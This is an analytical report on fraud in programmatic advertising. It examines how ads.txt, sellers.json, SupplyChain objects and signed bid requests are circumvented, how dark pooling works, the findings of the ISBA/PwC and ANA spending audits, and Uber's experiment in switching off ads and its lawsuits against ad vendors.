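Ads.txt therefore probably made it harder to sell counterfeits of well-known sites, but these figures don't show how much spoofing it prevented. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) argues that ads.txt and its companion standards cannot prevent fraud by themselves because of low adoption, misrepresentation and a lack of enforcement.

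### Fraud through listed sellers

Once buyers began to refuse unlisted sellers, a place on a publisher's list became valuable. AdExchanger's *Knock-Knock* describes a flood of emails from little-known companies that threatened to stop buying from publishers unless the publishers listed them. A video agency called Thrive+ told one large publisher that it had been buying a "substantial amount" of the publisher's ad space. The agency's head later conceded this was untrue. In the same email, the agency asked to have its accounts listed as DIRECT, as if they belonged to the publisher itself.

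She explained that her relationships with SpotX, Google and AOL all depended on getting into publishers' files. The exchanges' new checks had given her a reason to pressure publishers. At least two popular sites listed the agency. SpotX ended its relationship with the agency after learning about its practices. Digiday's *‘It is a sticking plaster’* reports that another publisher received as many as five requests a day from unknown companies around the time ads.txt appeared, but later received only about one a week.

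A fraudster can also get past ads.txt without persuading the publisher, by fooling a careless reseller on the publisher's list. DoubleVerify's *Ads.txt Under Attack* (2025) describes a fraudster who copies a well-known site and applies to one of its listed resellers, posing as a legitimate publisher with exclusive traffic. If the reseller approves the account without much checking, the fraudster can send the reseller bot traffic under the well-known site's name. The offer passes the ads.txt check because it reaches buyers through an authorized reseller. DoubleVerify, which sells protection against ad fraud, found a botnet using this method in late 2018. It has since counted more than 100 such cases, with a significant increase over the past five years.

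The 404bot, which began operating in 2018, also got around the check by running bots on counterfeit pages and selling the ads through companies that a few hundred publishers had listed. The head of the threat lab at Integral Ad Science, another fraud-detection company, called those publishers' files "huge" in AdExchanger's *By Sneaking Into Ads.txt Files, The 404bot Cost Advertisers $15 Million*.

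The bot's name comes from the error code for a missing web page, because it invented addresses for articles that the publishers had never run. A buyer could have caught many of the fakes by trying to open the page, but an ads.txt check does not include that step. Integral Ad Science's *IAS Threat Lab Calls for Industry To Update Ads.txt Files to Stop* (2020) estimated that the scheme had affected more than 1.5 billion video ads and cost over $15 million, or about $10 per thousand ads. This is a vendor's estimate, and there is no court record to check it against.

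A publisher can reduce this risk by keeping its list short. The New York Times allowed no resellers in its file and worked with only a handful of partners, with whom it had contracts and regular meetings. That is harder for a publisher that relies on resellers for income. Erik Requidan of the publisher Intermarkets advised other publishers not to list any company they weren't already working with, but admitted that some were desperate to meet their year-end revenue targets.

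A short ads.txt list does not protect against a fraudster who owns a similar domain. In May 2025 DoubleVerify warned about Synthetic Echo, a network of more than 200 websites filled with low-quality AI-generated articles, with names such as nbcsportz.com and cbsnewz.com. The sites had nearly identical ads.txt files, some with lines copied from reputable publishers such as CNN (DoubleVerify, 2025). Money from sales through CNN's accounts would presumably go to CNN, so the copied lines were probably meant to make the sites look respectable. Investigators found more of the network's sites by searching for repeated ads.txt files.

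The alert gives no figure for what advertisers lost. These sites did not need to break the ads.txt rules to make money. The owner of nbcsportz.com may decide who sells that site's ad space, so a buyer who checks one of those sellers against the site's ads.txt file will correctly find that the seller has permission. NBC has no control over that file, even if its own list is accurate.

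## Reseller chains: disclosure files, pooled accounts and signed requests

An ads.txt check shows whether a website has authorized an account to sell its ad space, but not who owns the account or which other companies passed the offer along before it reached the buyer. In April 2019 the IAB Tech Lab proposed two more standards to fill this gap, the sellers.json file and the SupplyChain object. AdExchanger's *Meet Sellers.json* described the sellers.json file as the inverse of ads.txt. With all three standards, a buyer should be able to trace an offer back to the publisher.

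### Tracing one offer back to its publisher

A sellers.json entry contains an account number and normally the name and web domain of the account's owner. It also labels the owner as PUBLISHER if it sells its own ad space, INTERMEDIARY if it is a reseller, or BOTH. The ad company Equativ says in its help pages that the same account number appears in its sellers.json file, in ads.txt and in the SupplyChain object.

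The SupplyChain object is a list that sellers extend as they pass on an offer. According to PPC Land's *SupplyChain object*, the first seller creates the list with a single entry and marks it complete. Each reseller must copy the list and add its own entry. A reseller that receives an offer without a list starts a new one and marks it incomplete. A reseller that is unwilling to add itself must not send a list.

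Suppose a newspaper offers an ad slot through a supply-side platform. The platform passes the offer to a reseller, the reseller passes it to an exchange, and the exchange sends it to a buying platform with this list:

| Entry in the SupplyChain object | Who should own the account | Where the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| ssp.example, account 101 | The newspaper, as a publisher | The supply-side platform's sellers.json |
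| reseller.example, account 202 | The supply-side platform, as an intermediary | The reseller's sellers.json |
| exchange.example, account 303 | The reseller, as an intermediary | The exchange's sellers.json |

The buyer checks the entries from last to first. The request came from exchange.example, so the last entry must have that name. The exchange's file shows that account 303 belongs to the reseller, the reseller's file shows that account 202 belongs to the supply-side platform, and the platform's file shows that account 101 belongs to the newspaper. Finally, the buyer opens the newspaper's ads.txt file, which should list account 101 as DIRECT and the other two as RESELLER.

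Suppose the reseller wants to look like the original source, because buyers prefer short chains. It deletes the earlier entries, so the buyer receives a list with only account 303. The exchange's file still shows that account 303 belongs to an intermediary, so the buyer can tell that earlier entries are missing. The reseller can avoid detection this way only if the exchange has recorded it as a publisher.

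Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023) collected sellers.json files from 2,682 domains for *The Devil is in the Details* and found 33 ad companies that were listed as resellers in some files and as publishers in others. One of them, Kiosked, was listed as a publisher in the files of 67 other companies. Some of these entries may have been clerical errors, but seven months later the number of companies with conflicting listings had risen to 37. At the ad company AdYouLike, several account holders had registered facebook.com as their own website, which suggests that nobody had reviewed these entries.

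### Four links at 90 percent

Matching files provide little assurance unless each company checked its supplier before writing the entry. The newspaper's offer goes to the supply-side platform, then to the reseller, the exchange and the buying platform. At each of these four links, the company receiving the offer should check the company sending it.

Suppose each company does this properly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four do so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. In about a third of chains, at least one company will fail to check properly. For 90 percent of chains to be checked properly at every step, each company would need to do so 97.4 percent of the time.

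In practice the checks are probably not independent. Careless companies may do business with each other, which would concentrate the missed checks in fewer chains and raise the share of sound chains above 66 percent. That wouldn't help much against a determined fraudster, who needs to find only one chain that nobody checks closely and can then send all his traffic through it.

Real chains have been worse than this example. In October 2023, HUMAN (formerly White Ops) examined bid requests that it was protecting. PPC Land reports that 79 percent of the requests had a SupplyChain object. Of those objects, 98 percent declared the chain complete, but only 42 percent passed full validation, so a buyer could fully confirm the list in only about a third of all the requests.

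HUMAN attributed most of the failures to mistakes rather than fraud. Different companies maintain the files, and one typing error can make an honest chain fail, so strict enforcement would block honest offers too. A buyer that refused every offer with a faulty list would have turned away more than half of the offers that included a list.

A more recent count, which the trade association IAB Europe reported in August 2025, covers only the public files. Of 2,054 European news publishers, 73 percent had an ads.txt file. Nearly all the lines in those files were valid, and about 79 percent matched an entry in a sellers.json file. But only about 61 percent of attempts to collect the sellers.json files succeeded. Neither IAB Europe's figures nor HUMAN's measure how often buyers refuse a chain that fails.

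Even a correct entry may leave out the owner's name, because the standard lets an ad company mark an account as confidential. A buyer can then still match the account number but can't tell who owns the account. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found that Google's file contained almost 1.3 million accounts in March 2023, 76 percent of them confidential. Google says many account holders are individuals who registered under their own names.

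### Three websites and one account

Pooling means selling the inventory of several websites through one seller account. The industry calls it dark pooling when the sites are unrelated. Vekaria and colleagues use their example of the sports site that lends out its seller ID to show how it can defeat the checks without anyone forging a record.

The owner of a reputable site, sportsnews.example, applies for an account at an exchange, which vets the owner and issues a seller ID. The owner also runs nbanews.example and uses the same ID there, as the exchange expects. Then the owner lets someone else's site, fakesportsnews.example, use the ID in return for a share of its ad revenue. The exchange would have rejected that site for its low quality.

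The low-quality site adds the shared account to its own ads.txt file and marks it DIRECT. When a reader opens one of its pages, the bid request contains the site's real name and the shared seller ID. The buyer finds the account in the site's ads.txt file and in the exchange's sellers.json file, which lists it under a publisher the exchange has vetted. The SupplyChain object has one entry and is complete. All the formal checks pass, and the buyer pays for an ad on a site nobody at the exchange has looked at.

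The one clue is that the exchange's file gives sportsnews.example as the account's domain, but the request comes from fakesportsnews.example. A request from the honest sister site, nbanews.example, produces the same mismatch, so buyers who refused all such requests would refuse that site too. A company with 50 local newspapers would then need 50 accounts at every exchange, and its smallest papers might not qualify, because some exchanges require a minimum amount of traffic. Small independent publishers would have a similar problem, since many of them reach the large exchanges only through an intermediary's shared account.

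A narrower rule might work better. Papadogiannakis and colleagues propose that each sellers.json entry for a DIRECT account should list every website allowed to use it, with a limit on the number of sites. The buyer could then accept nbanews.example and refuse fakesportsnews.example. But someone at the exchange would have to find out who owns each site, which is the same vetting that the shared account made it possible to skip.

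Google already identifies individual publishers in one of its programs, Multiple Customer Management, which lets a "parent" company manage ad space for many "child" publishers. The SupplyChain object has separate entries for the parent and the child. Google can build a complete list of entries only if the parent provides the child's seller ID, so the buyer still depends on the parent to identify the child correctly.

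### How much pooling goes on

To measure pooling, Vekaria and colleagues collected ads.txt and sellers.json files in February 2022. They found about 79,000 pools, which are seller IDs listed by more than one website. About 8,700 of these pools included at least one of 669 websites that the researchers had identified as sources of misinformation. Those pools had an average of 412 sites, compared with 20 for the rest, and 85 percent of them mixed sites with different owners, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

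These numbers are based only on what websites wrote in their files, and any site can copy another's ID into its own file. For stronger evidence, the researchers had an automated browser load each misinformation site twice and searched the ad traffic for seller IDs belonging to someone else. They confirmed that 297 pools were in use across 38 exchanges. At least 203 of them combined sites with different owners, 15 had a single owner, and the researchers couldn't classify the other 79. The true number of pools in use is probably higher, because the traffic reaching a browser mostly contains winning bids and some ad companies scramble the IDs.

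The largest of the mixed pools included 47 misinformation sites. They shared an ID at PubMatic, a large ad company, that did not appear in PubMatic's own sellers.json file. A buyer could have exposed this pool using the existing standards, by looking up the ID and finding no such account.

The researchers also visited each site ten times and clicked on the ads to identify the advertisers. They found 55 reputable brands, including Nike, Microsoft and Harvard, counting a brand as reputable if its own website was among the 1,000 most popular on the web. More than half of the misinformation sites in a dark pool had ads from these brands, compared with less than a third of those outside one. This doesn't prove that pooling brought in the reputable brands, because the pooled sites may also have been bigger or more serious about selling ads.

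When the researchers wrote to the 55 brands, 11 replied. Eight said they had been unaware of the ads and had not meant to advertise on these sites. Four confirmed they were using a brand-safety service, which is supposed to keep ads away from unsuitable pages. One brand could not find the website in the records its buying platform provided, and suspected dark pooling.

Some intermediaries kept misinformation sites out of their pools much better than others. About a quarter of the pools that used accounts owned by the ad company GumGum included such a site, compared with none of the 313 pools that used accounts owned by TownNews. TownNews had an easier job because it serves local news organizations, but its record suggests that a shared account can be safe if its owner is selective about clients.

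### Where the money could go

Papadogiannakis and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 on a much larger scale. They visited almost 7 million domains, found ads.txt files on about 457,000, and counted only accounts that websites had marked DIRECT. This test was stricter than Vekaria and colleagues', because a website that marks an account DIRECT is claiming to control it. Most registration records are private, so Papadogiannakis and colleagues could identify the owners of only 3,981 websites, but they still found almost 15,000 pools that combined sites with different owners.

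One of the DIRECT account numbers appeared on 42,412 websites. It belonged to 33Across, an ad network, and the company that issued it openly listed 33Across as an intermediary. That many website owners are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. The researchers suspect that some resellers tell their clients to list the reseller's account as the client's own.

This also means a publisher may be in a pool without knowing it. The researchers found that *New Scientist* and the British broadcaster GB News, which appeared to be unrelated, had listed the same two account numbers as DIRECT. They thought ad companies might have arranged this without either publisher realizing. All revenue from ads sold through one of these numbers would go into the same account, whichever site showed the ad.

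The study's map of revenue flows is based on the same files. Whenever a fake news site shared an account at a major ad network, the researchers drew a line from the network to the site. All five networks they mapped had lines to fake news sites, and the heaviest came from Google and Lijit. The lines show routes that money could take, not observed payments.

The dollar estimates are also rough. The researchers used Google's revenue calculator to estimate what 146 of the questionable websites that were clients of resellers posing as publishers could earn from their traffic, and got about $36,000 a year each, or $5.3 million in total. But the calculator estimates what a site might earn from all its ads, so the amount that passed through the mislabeled accounts could be far smaller. The study's claim that earlier work underestimated dark pooling "by a factor of 15" refers to the size of the pools,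 not revenue. The average pool containing a fake news site was 15 times larger in the full sample than among the 100,000 most popular websites.

*Before & After* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, avoids the problem of copied account numbers. It counts a business relationship only if both the website and the ad network listed it. The study compares files from December 2021 and January 2024, before and after the European Commission issued a stronger voluntary code in June 2022. Under that code, leading ad companies and platforms promised to cut off advertising revenue to disinformation.

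By January 2024, Google had dropped 51 percent of the misinformation sites it worked with and Amazon had dropped 37 percent, but six of the nine largest networks had dropped 5.4 percent or less. The networks had mostly cut ties with sites that had few visitors. They still worked with most of the 88 popular sites, which each had at least about 290,000 visits a month, and Amazon and Microsoft worked with more of these than before. The networks had listed these clients in their own files, so they would not have learned anything new from better disclosure.

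### What happened when researchers told the companies

Many companies may not have noticed the faults. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* describes a nine-month experiment that tested whether telling them would help. It covered about 1,700 popular publishers, 644 ad networks and 635 advertisers. The researchers randomly split each group into thirds. They sent one third an email from university researchers and another third an email with the branding of Check My Ads, an activist group. The remaining third received no email until the study was over.

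Some of the replies show how the faults arise. One publisher admitted that it had always added whatever lines an exchange asked for. Another cleaned up its own file but did not know how to contact the other companies involved. One ad network insisted that the report was wrong, yet within hours it added a note to its sellers.json file saying that it no longer worked with the misinformation publisher.

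The researchers matched each company they had emailed with a similar one they had not, and compared the two over the following weeks. The emailed company did better in 82 percent of the ad network pairs and 54 percent of the publisher pairs. The publisher result is weak because the emailed company could do better in about half of the pairs by chance. Ad networks probably did better than publishers because they issue the seller IDs and can withdraw them.

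The average effects are less encouraging. Ad networks that received an email reduced the number of pooled IDs they had issued by an average of only 0.7 relative to their matches. The averages on the study's other three measures went in the wrong direction. For example, the number of problematic sites using a notified publisher's ID rose by 2.9 relative to publishers that weren't notified. These figures suggest that many ad networks fixed a little, while a smaller number of companies got worse by enough to cancel out most of the gains. The study nevertheless concludes that notifications are an effective way to reduce dark pooling.

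Large buyers have more leverage than researchers because they can withhold money. In April 2025 Google's buying platform, Display & Video 360, let all its users block individual seller IDs, according to PPC Land. Blocking IDs is better suited to pooling than a list of banned websites, since it works even if the bid request has the wrong site name. But it costs 1.5 percent of the advertiser's media spending, and the advertiser has to know which IDs to block. Blocking a pooled ID also cuts off any honest sites that use it.

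Another option is to shorten the chain. In July 2025, Google opened a test of a system that lets outside exchanges pay publishers directly (*2025 Authorized Buyers releases archive*, 2025). Using the 90 percent figure from the earlier example, going from four links to three would raise the share of chains with no missed check from 66 to 73 percent.

### Signing the bid request

None of these files protects the contents of the bid request. A dishonest reseller on the newspaper's ads.txt list can still change the site's name or the reader's location before passing the offer on. Curt Larson of the ad company Sharethrough told Digiday in 2018 that this need to trust resellers was the most basic loophole in ads.txt. He was one of the main contributors to ads.cert, a plan to close the loophole with digital signatures.

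IAB Tech Lab's *Ads.cert v1.0* (2018) describes a digital signature system in which the publisher keeps a private key secret and posts the matching public key on its website. When a reader opens a page, the publisher's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from certain details of the bid request, and the signature travels with the request. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed those details and that nobody has changed them since. Email providers use a similar method to verify which domain sent a message.

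The signed details include the site's domain, the type of ad, the transaction number, the time, and the reader's internet address, device and privacy choices. Everyone who handles the request can still read it, but if a reseller replaces one site's name with another, the signature no longer matches.

The publisher can hold the private key itself or entrust it to one company, such as its ad server provider. Whoever has the key can sign requests that never came from the publisher's site. The designers therefore recommended replacing keys about every 90 days and checking that the number of signatures matched the site's traffic.

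Signatures would stop only some kinds of pooling. Fakesportsnews.example could not call itself sportsnews.example unless the reputable site's owner also shared its private key. But it could still sell through the borrowed account by signing requests with its own name and key, and those signatures would be valid because the name was accurate.

Signed requests can also be copied and sold more than once. Suppose a dishonest exchange receives one signed request for a video ad on the newspaper's site. It sends copies to ten buying platforms, as an honest exchange might do in an ordinary auction. But instead of choosing one winner, it sells the slot to all ten, places one ad on the newspaper's site and puts the other nine on a worthless page. All ten signatures are valid, and each buyer sees the transaction number only once, so nobody would notice unless the buyers compared records. *Establishing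 Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* warns of this copying and notes that even a single platform could buy the same request twice if it didn't check for duplicates.

A fraudster can also load the newspaper's real page in a hidden frame on another site, so that the newspaper's own software signs a request for an ad that no reader will see. A signature also wouldn't reveal that a visitor to the real page was a bot.

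*Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* proposes to address copying by having every intermediary add its own signature, so that an auditor could work out which company had copied or altered an offer. In laboratory tests, this added at most 2.6 milliseconds at each ad platform, compared with the up to 300 milliseconds that an auction usually lasts. A company could still lie, but it would have difficulty denying it afterward.

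### Why the text file spread faster

The Tech Lab expected companies to start using the 2018 version of ads.cert in early 2019. But it was part of OpenRTB 3.0, a new version of the bid request standard, and *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* still described it as a beta in December 2020. The Tech Lab was still extending the previous version of the standard in 2022, when it released OpenRTB 2.6.

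IAB Tech Lab's *ads.cert Primer* (2021) introduces a redesigned version of ads.cert, in which companies publish their public keys through the domain name system, the directory that browsers use to find websites. Each company signs the contents, time and intended recipient of the messages it sends to the next one. This makes it harder for an outsider to impersonate an ad company or change a message on the way. But the new version lacks some of the original's protection, because a dishonest reseller can sign a false message with its own key.

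There is little sign that the new version has spread either. The Tech Lab's published code for it, *ads.cert*, is labeled a proof of concept that is not meant for use in its current form. Prebid's *Ads Cert*, a guide to widely used open-source software for selling ads, describes the software's support for the system as experimental. Companies would be unlikely to rely on such software for billions of auctions a day, though these notices don't show how many use it.

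Part of the explanation may be that intermediaries didn't want signatures. AdMonsters' *OpenRTB 3.0* points out that they nearly always get their cut whether or not someone has cheated the advertiser. That can't be the whole explanation, because intermediaries had the same reason to resist ads.txt and the SupplyChain object. By late 2023 most bid requests included a SupplyChain object, even though it exposes resellers that might prefer to stay hidden.

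Technical difficulty probably explains more. Ads.txt needed only a few lines of text and no change to the bid request. The SupplyChain object changed the bid request, but companies could add it to the versions of OpenRTB they already used. The original ads.cert required a new version of OpenRTB, software to sign each request, and a secure way to store and replace keys. The laboratory tests suggest that this work was the obstacle, rather than the time needed to calculate a signature.

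Signatures also lacked a powerful sponsor. Google had broken the deadlock over ads.txt, and in 2020 it set a June deadline for sellers.json in its own ad-selling system. A Google employee helped write the 2018 ads.cert specification, but the Tech Lab left it in beta until companies had tried it. Publishers and buyers therefore each had a reason to wait for the other.

Finally, ads.txt had already made the crudest counterfeits harder to sell. The designers of ads.cert said its main added benefit was protection against companies that misuse account numbers already on a publisher's list. That misuse is a real problem, but publishers can also reduce it without cryptography by shortening their ads.txt lists.

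## Audits, lawsuits and late payment: what buyers did

Ads.txt, sellers.json and signed bid requests rely on sellers and intermediaries to describe themselves honestly. Because the money is theirs, advertisers can also audit the companies between them and the publisher, stop buying, sue, or delay payment.

### Following the money in Britain

In January 2018 ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers, set out to learn how much of its members' programmatic spending reached publishers. Fifteen advertisers, including Unilever, Tesco and British Airways, helped pay the accounting firm PwC to investigate. Twelve publishers, including The Guardian and the Telegraph, agreed to share their revenue data. PwC then tried to match each ad in the buyers' records with the same ad in the sellers' records.

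ISBA (2020) reported that publishers received 51 percent of what the advertisers spent. Agencies, platforms and other technology companies took 34 percent in fees that PwC could identify. The remaining 15 percent went missing between the buying platform's record of its winning bid and the supply-side platform's record of the money coming in for the same sale. This gap ranged from zero to 86 percent across supply chains.

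PwC could not explain the gap. Some of the money may have gone to hidden fees or to companies that resold the ad space to one another. But part of the gap may have come from currency conversions and incomplete data, and nobody would have taken that part.

The 51 percent figure also covers only a small part of the spending. The advertisers had bought 267 million impressions from the 12 publishers, and PwC could match only 31 million of them, or 12 percent. PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* argues that the main finding was how hard it was to get usable data.

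The first difficulty was getting permission to use the data. As many as four companies had to approve the release of one set of data about one part of one chain, and some didn't know what permission they needed. An advertiser and a publisher could not compare their records on their own, even if both wanted to, because companies between them held the details. The companies also recorded dates and currencies in different formats and used different terms for revenue. Collecting the data took more than a year, and the study ran nine months late.

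All the participants were volunteers from the best-known part of the market, and PwC expected the rest to look worse. According to the advertisers' own records, each advertiser's ads appeared on an average of 40,524 websites, and only 19 percent of the advertisers' impressions went to the 12 publishers in the study.

Afterwards an industry task force wrote a standard permission letter and a standard list of data fields, and PwC repeated the study. The second study, published in 2023, had much better results. AdExchanger reports that PwC matched 58 percent of impressions, the missing share fell to 3 percent, and publishers received 65 percent of the money. AdExchanger puts the earlier missing share at 17 percent, rather than the 15 percent in ISBA's original report.

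The publishers' share rose by 14 percentage points, and the missing share fell by about as much. Intermediaries may have stopped taking money that nobody could see, or the money may have been reaching publishers all along and PwC found it because the records were better. The totals fit either explanation, and the two samples may not be comparable anyway because the first study matched so few impressions.

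### What a dollar bought in the United States

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, also checked the quality of the ads in its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023). Twenty-one companies shared records of $123 million in spending from September 2022 to January 2023. Of each dollar that entered a buying platform, 29 cents went to platform fees and other transaction costs, 35 cents bought ads that failed ANA's quality tests, and 36 cents bought ads that passed.

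An ad failed if a bot loaded it, if it did not appear properly on a screen, if nobody could measure whether it had appeared properly, or if it ran on a "made for advertising" site, which exists only to carry ads. Such a site may have human visitors and an accurate ads.txt file, so bot detectors and checks of authorized sellers can both miss it. These sites received 15 percent of the advertisers' money and 21 percent of their impressions.

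The 36 cents is not comparable with ISBA's 51 percent. ISBA counted all the money that reached publishers, whether or not anyone saw the ads, and it included agency fees, which ANA left out. The advertisers did not necessarily waste the other 64 cents, because platforms provide a service for their fees and people may have seen some of the ads that nobody could measure.

Each advertiser's ads ran on an average of 44,000 websites and apps, with a range from 3,627 to 222,534. But 3,000 of those sites supplied 86 percent of all the impressions in the study. In part of the data, sites outside the top 3,000 had twice the rate of invalid traffic found on the 500 largest.

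Taking part was difficult here too. Of the 67 interested companies, 46 could not get past the legal and other obstacles to obtaining records of their own purchases. The 21 that succeeded probably had better contracts and more attentive staff than most advertisers. Several large intermediaries, including The Trade Desk and Amazon, chose not to participate. ANA nevertheless extrapolated from the 21 volunteers to the whole $88 billion market and announced that advertisers could use $22 billion of it more productively.

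ANA has since turned the study into a regular benchmark. The table shows how each dollar was split. The figures up to early 2026 come from ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), and those for the second quarter come from a later release, ANA (2026).

| Period | Bought ads that passed the tests | Transaction costs | Bought ads that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | 36% | 29% | 35% |
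| 2024 | 43.9% | 29.8% | 26.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36.3% | 23.7% | 40.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 43.3% | 25.9% | 30.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45.1% | 27.2% | 27.7% |

The 45.1 percent is a record, but it is barely higher than the 2024 figure, and at the end of 2025 almost all the progress since 2023 had disappeared. The group of advertisers in the benchmark also kept changing. It grew from 35 in the last quarter of 2025 to 66 in the first quarter of 2026.

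The share of money going to made-for-advertising sites changed much more, falling from 15 percent in the 2023 study to around half a percent in 2025, then rising to 1.1 percent in early 2026. Part of the fall comes from a change in what ANA measured. The benchmark added internet-connected television in 2024, according to HispanicAd's *2024 Programmatic Benchmark Study*, and ANA says television has no such sites. Television made up 47.5 percent of spending in early 2026. Without it, the share would be about 2 percent, still far below the 2023 figure.

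Invalid traffic accounted for 0.1 percent of spending in the second quarter of 2026. That figure covers only the bots that the advertisers' verification companies recognized. An ad that an undetected bot loaded on an ordinary site probably counts among the 45.1 percent that passed.

### Fewer sellers and shorter paths

When several routes lead to the same ad slot, a buyer can pick the shortest and tell its buying platform to ignore the others. The industry calls this supply-path optimization. It leaves fewer intermediaries for the buyer to check and fewer that charge fees.

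In 2023 ANA also told advertisers to buy from 75 to 100 trusted sellers, which would still give them access to thousands of good websites, and to use five to seven supply-side platforms. The study's 21 participants had used 54 between them. ANA recommended a list of approved sites instead of a list of banned ones, because new sites appear every day, faster than anyone can ban them. Finally, it advised advertisers to sign their own contracts with platforms so that they have a right to the data. By late 2025 half the participants in the benchmark had done so, according to ANA (2025).

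If shorter paths caused the improvement, transaction costs should have fallen. They did fall by about six percentage points between 2024 and the end of 2025, but then rose again by more than half that amount. By mid-2026 they were less than two points below the 2023 figure. ANA attributed the gains of early 2026 to ads being visible on screen more often, not to cheaper supply paths.

Advertisers don't seem to have cut the number of sites they use much either. For the first quarter of 2026, the ANA split its participants into a better and a worse half by how much of their money bought ads that passed its tests. The better half used an average of 32,998 sites and apps, and the worse half used 67,049. The average across both halves is about 50,000, more than in 2023, although the 2026 count also includes television apps.

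The contrast between the two halves suggests that a shorter list of sites helps, but transaction costs were similar in both, at 27.1 and 29.5 percent. Most of the difference came from ads that nobody could measure or that did not appear properly on a screen. Careful advertisers may both keep shorter lists and insist on better measurement, so the shorter list may not be what improved their results. ANA's claim that better quality lowers prices is another reason for caution about these comparisons, since the better half paid less per thousand ads in the first quarter of 2026 but more in the second.

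The disclosure files explain even less of the improvement. At least 12 of the 15 British advertisers were already using ads.txt in the first ISBA study, when 15 percent of the money was missing. An executive quoted by MediaPost credited the growing use of supply-chain signals for the better results in the second study. Those signals may have helped, but the standard permission letter and data list were introduced in the same period and directly addressed PwC's complaint. The files also can't show whether an ad appeared on a screen, so they probably didn't cause the American gains. Their main contribution may have been indirect, since a buyer needs them to tell a direct route from a resold one.

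Neither explanation fits the decline of made-for-advertising sites, which is the clearest improvement in these audits. Advertisers can reach a worthless site by a direct route, and restricted auctions did not keep these sites out either. In 2023 they took 14 percent of the spending in private marketplaces, where sellers invite particular buyers. That year, however, ANA estimated how much advertisers were spending on these sites, dozens of news stories repeated the figure, and trade groups published criteria for recognizing them. Advertisers could then ask for such sites to be excluded from their purchases. This account fits the timing, but it remains an inference because neither ISBA nor ANA assigned advertisers at random to different methods.

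### Uber switches off its ads

An audit can show that an ad appeared in front of a person but not whether it made any difference. Uber paid for ads meant to persuade people to install its app, and not knowing whether they worked cost it more than not knowing whether people saw them.

Kevin Frisch, a former head of performance marketing at Uber, later said in a podcast interview that the company had turned off about $100 million of its $150 million in annual ad spending and seen basically no change in the number of installs by riders. Many installs that Uber had credited to ads now came in as "organic", meaning that no ad appeared to have prompted them.

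Nobody can observe what persuaded a person to install an app, so measurement software typically credits a recent click on an ad. In click flooding, a fraudster exploits this by reporting huge numbers of clicks that never happened. Some of the phones named in those reports will belong to people who were about to install Uber anyway. When those people install it, the software finds a recent click and credits the fraudster.

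Inspecting the traffic may not expose this fraud, because the fraudster fakes only the click. The customer is real, installs the app herself on a real phone, and may take a ride that evening. Switching off the ads tests whether she would have come without them, and the fraudster can't change the result by making its clicks look more natural.

Suppose an app gets 1,000 installs a week and the software credits 600 of them to ads. If the company stops advertising and still gets 1,000 installs, the ads added nothing. If installs fall to 900, the ads were responsible for about 100, and the company was paying for about six installs for each one the ads produced.

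This test can mislead. Installs may stay level because the weather turned bad or a competitor raised its prices in the same week. Uber was also growing quickly and already famous, so growth from other causes could have hidden some loss. A company can reduce this problem by switching off ads in randomly chosen cities and comparing them with the rest. It also has to wait long enough, because people may respond to an ad weeks after seeing it. And if ads normally bring in 1 percent of installs, ordinary weekly variation will hide the loss of those installs.

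Fake installs create the opposite error. If a fraudster's software installs the app on phones that nobody uses, total installs will drop when the company stops paying, and the ads will appear to have worked. So the company needs to count something that costs more to fake, such as paid rides.

Finally, a switch-off can't distinguish fraud from honest ads that don't work. An ad network that shows real ads to people who were already going to install Uber would produce the same result as click flooding. That result is reason enough to stop buying, but it does not show a court that anyone lied.

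### The suits against Fetch and Phunware

In September 2017 Uber sued Fetch, the agency that bought its mobile ads, accusing it of billing for "nonexistent, nonviewable or fraudulent" advertising. Marketing Dive reported that Uber wanted at least $40 million in damages. Uber had also stopped paying Fetch, leaving five invoices unpaid. This kept Fetch from paying $3.09 million to Phunware, one of the ad networks it had hired. Phunware sued Uber for the money little more than a week after Uber sued Fetch.

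Fetch sued Uber over unpaid bills in January 2018, according to Reuters' *Uber is sued over payment for mobile ads it called fraudulent* (2018). A federal judge put the case on hold because it duplicated one in state court, Courthouse News' *More Uber Disputes* reports. Uber withdrew its complaint against Fetch in late 2018. In June 2019 it sued five of the networks that Fetch had used, along with roughly 100 companies it could not yet name, according to AdExchanger. An advertiser that pays an agency may not know who receives the money next.

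According to AdExchanger, Uber alleged in its case against Phunware that most of the traffic Phunware bought came from auto-redirects, which send people to the app store even if they haven't clicked an ad. Phunware allegedly reported that some clicks came from the game Temple Run 2 when they really came from a pornography search engine. Uber also accused Phunware of keeping kickbacks and rebates that belonged to Uber.

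Phunware lost before these claims reached trial. Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber, says that Phunware destroyed evidence, including logs that showed where Uber's ads had run and the files of an employee who had investigated the fraud. As a penalty, the court dismissed Phunware's suit and entered a default judgment for Uber. The companies then settled, for $6 million according to CHEQ, which sells protection against ad fraud.

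Uber therefore won money without a ruling on whether the installs were fraudulent. Its success depended on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents, and on catching the other side destroying them. Few advertisers could afford several years of litigation, and a smaller one would have had far less than $40 million at stake.

### When fraud stops paying

Withholding money is cheaper than suing to get it back, but it works only before the seller has been paid. The reasoning is simple arithmetic. Let V be the payout from a fraud, C its cost, and p the chance that the buyer detects it before paying. The fraudster expects to receive (1 − p)V, so the fraud is profitable when

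(1 − p)V > C

Suppose the payout is $100 and the cost is $20. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the fraudster receives $50 on average and makes a profit of $30. At 80 percent the fraudster only breaks even, and above that the fraud loses money. If the cost is only $5, detection has to exceed 95 percent before the fraud loses money. Bots are so hard to deter partly because they cost little to run.

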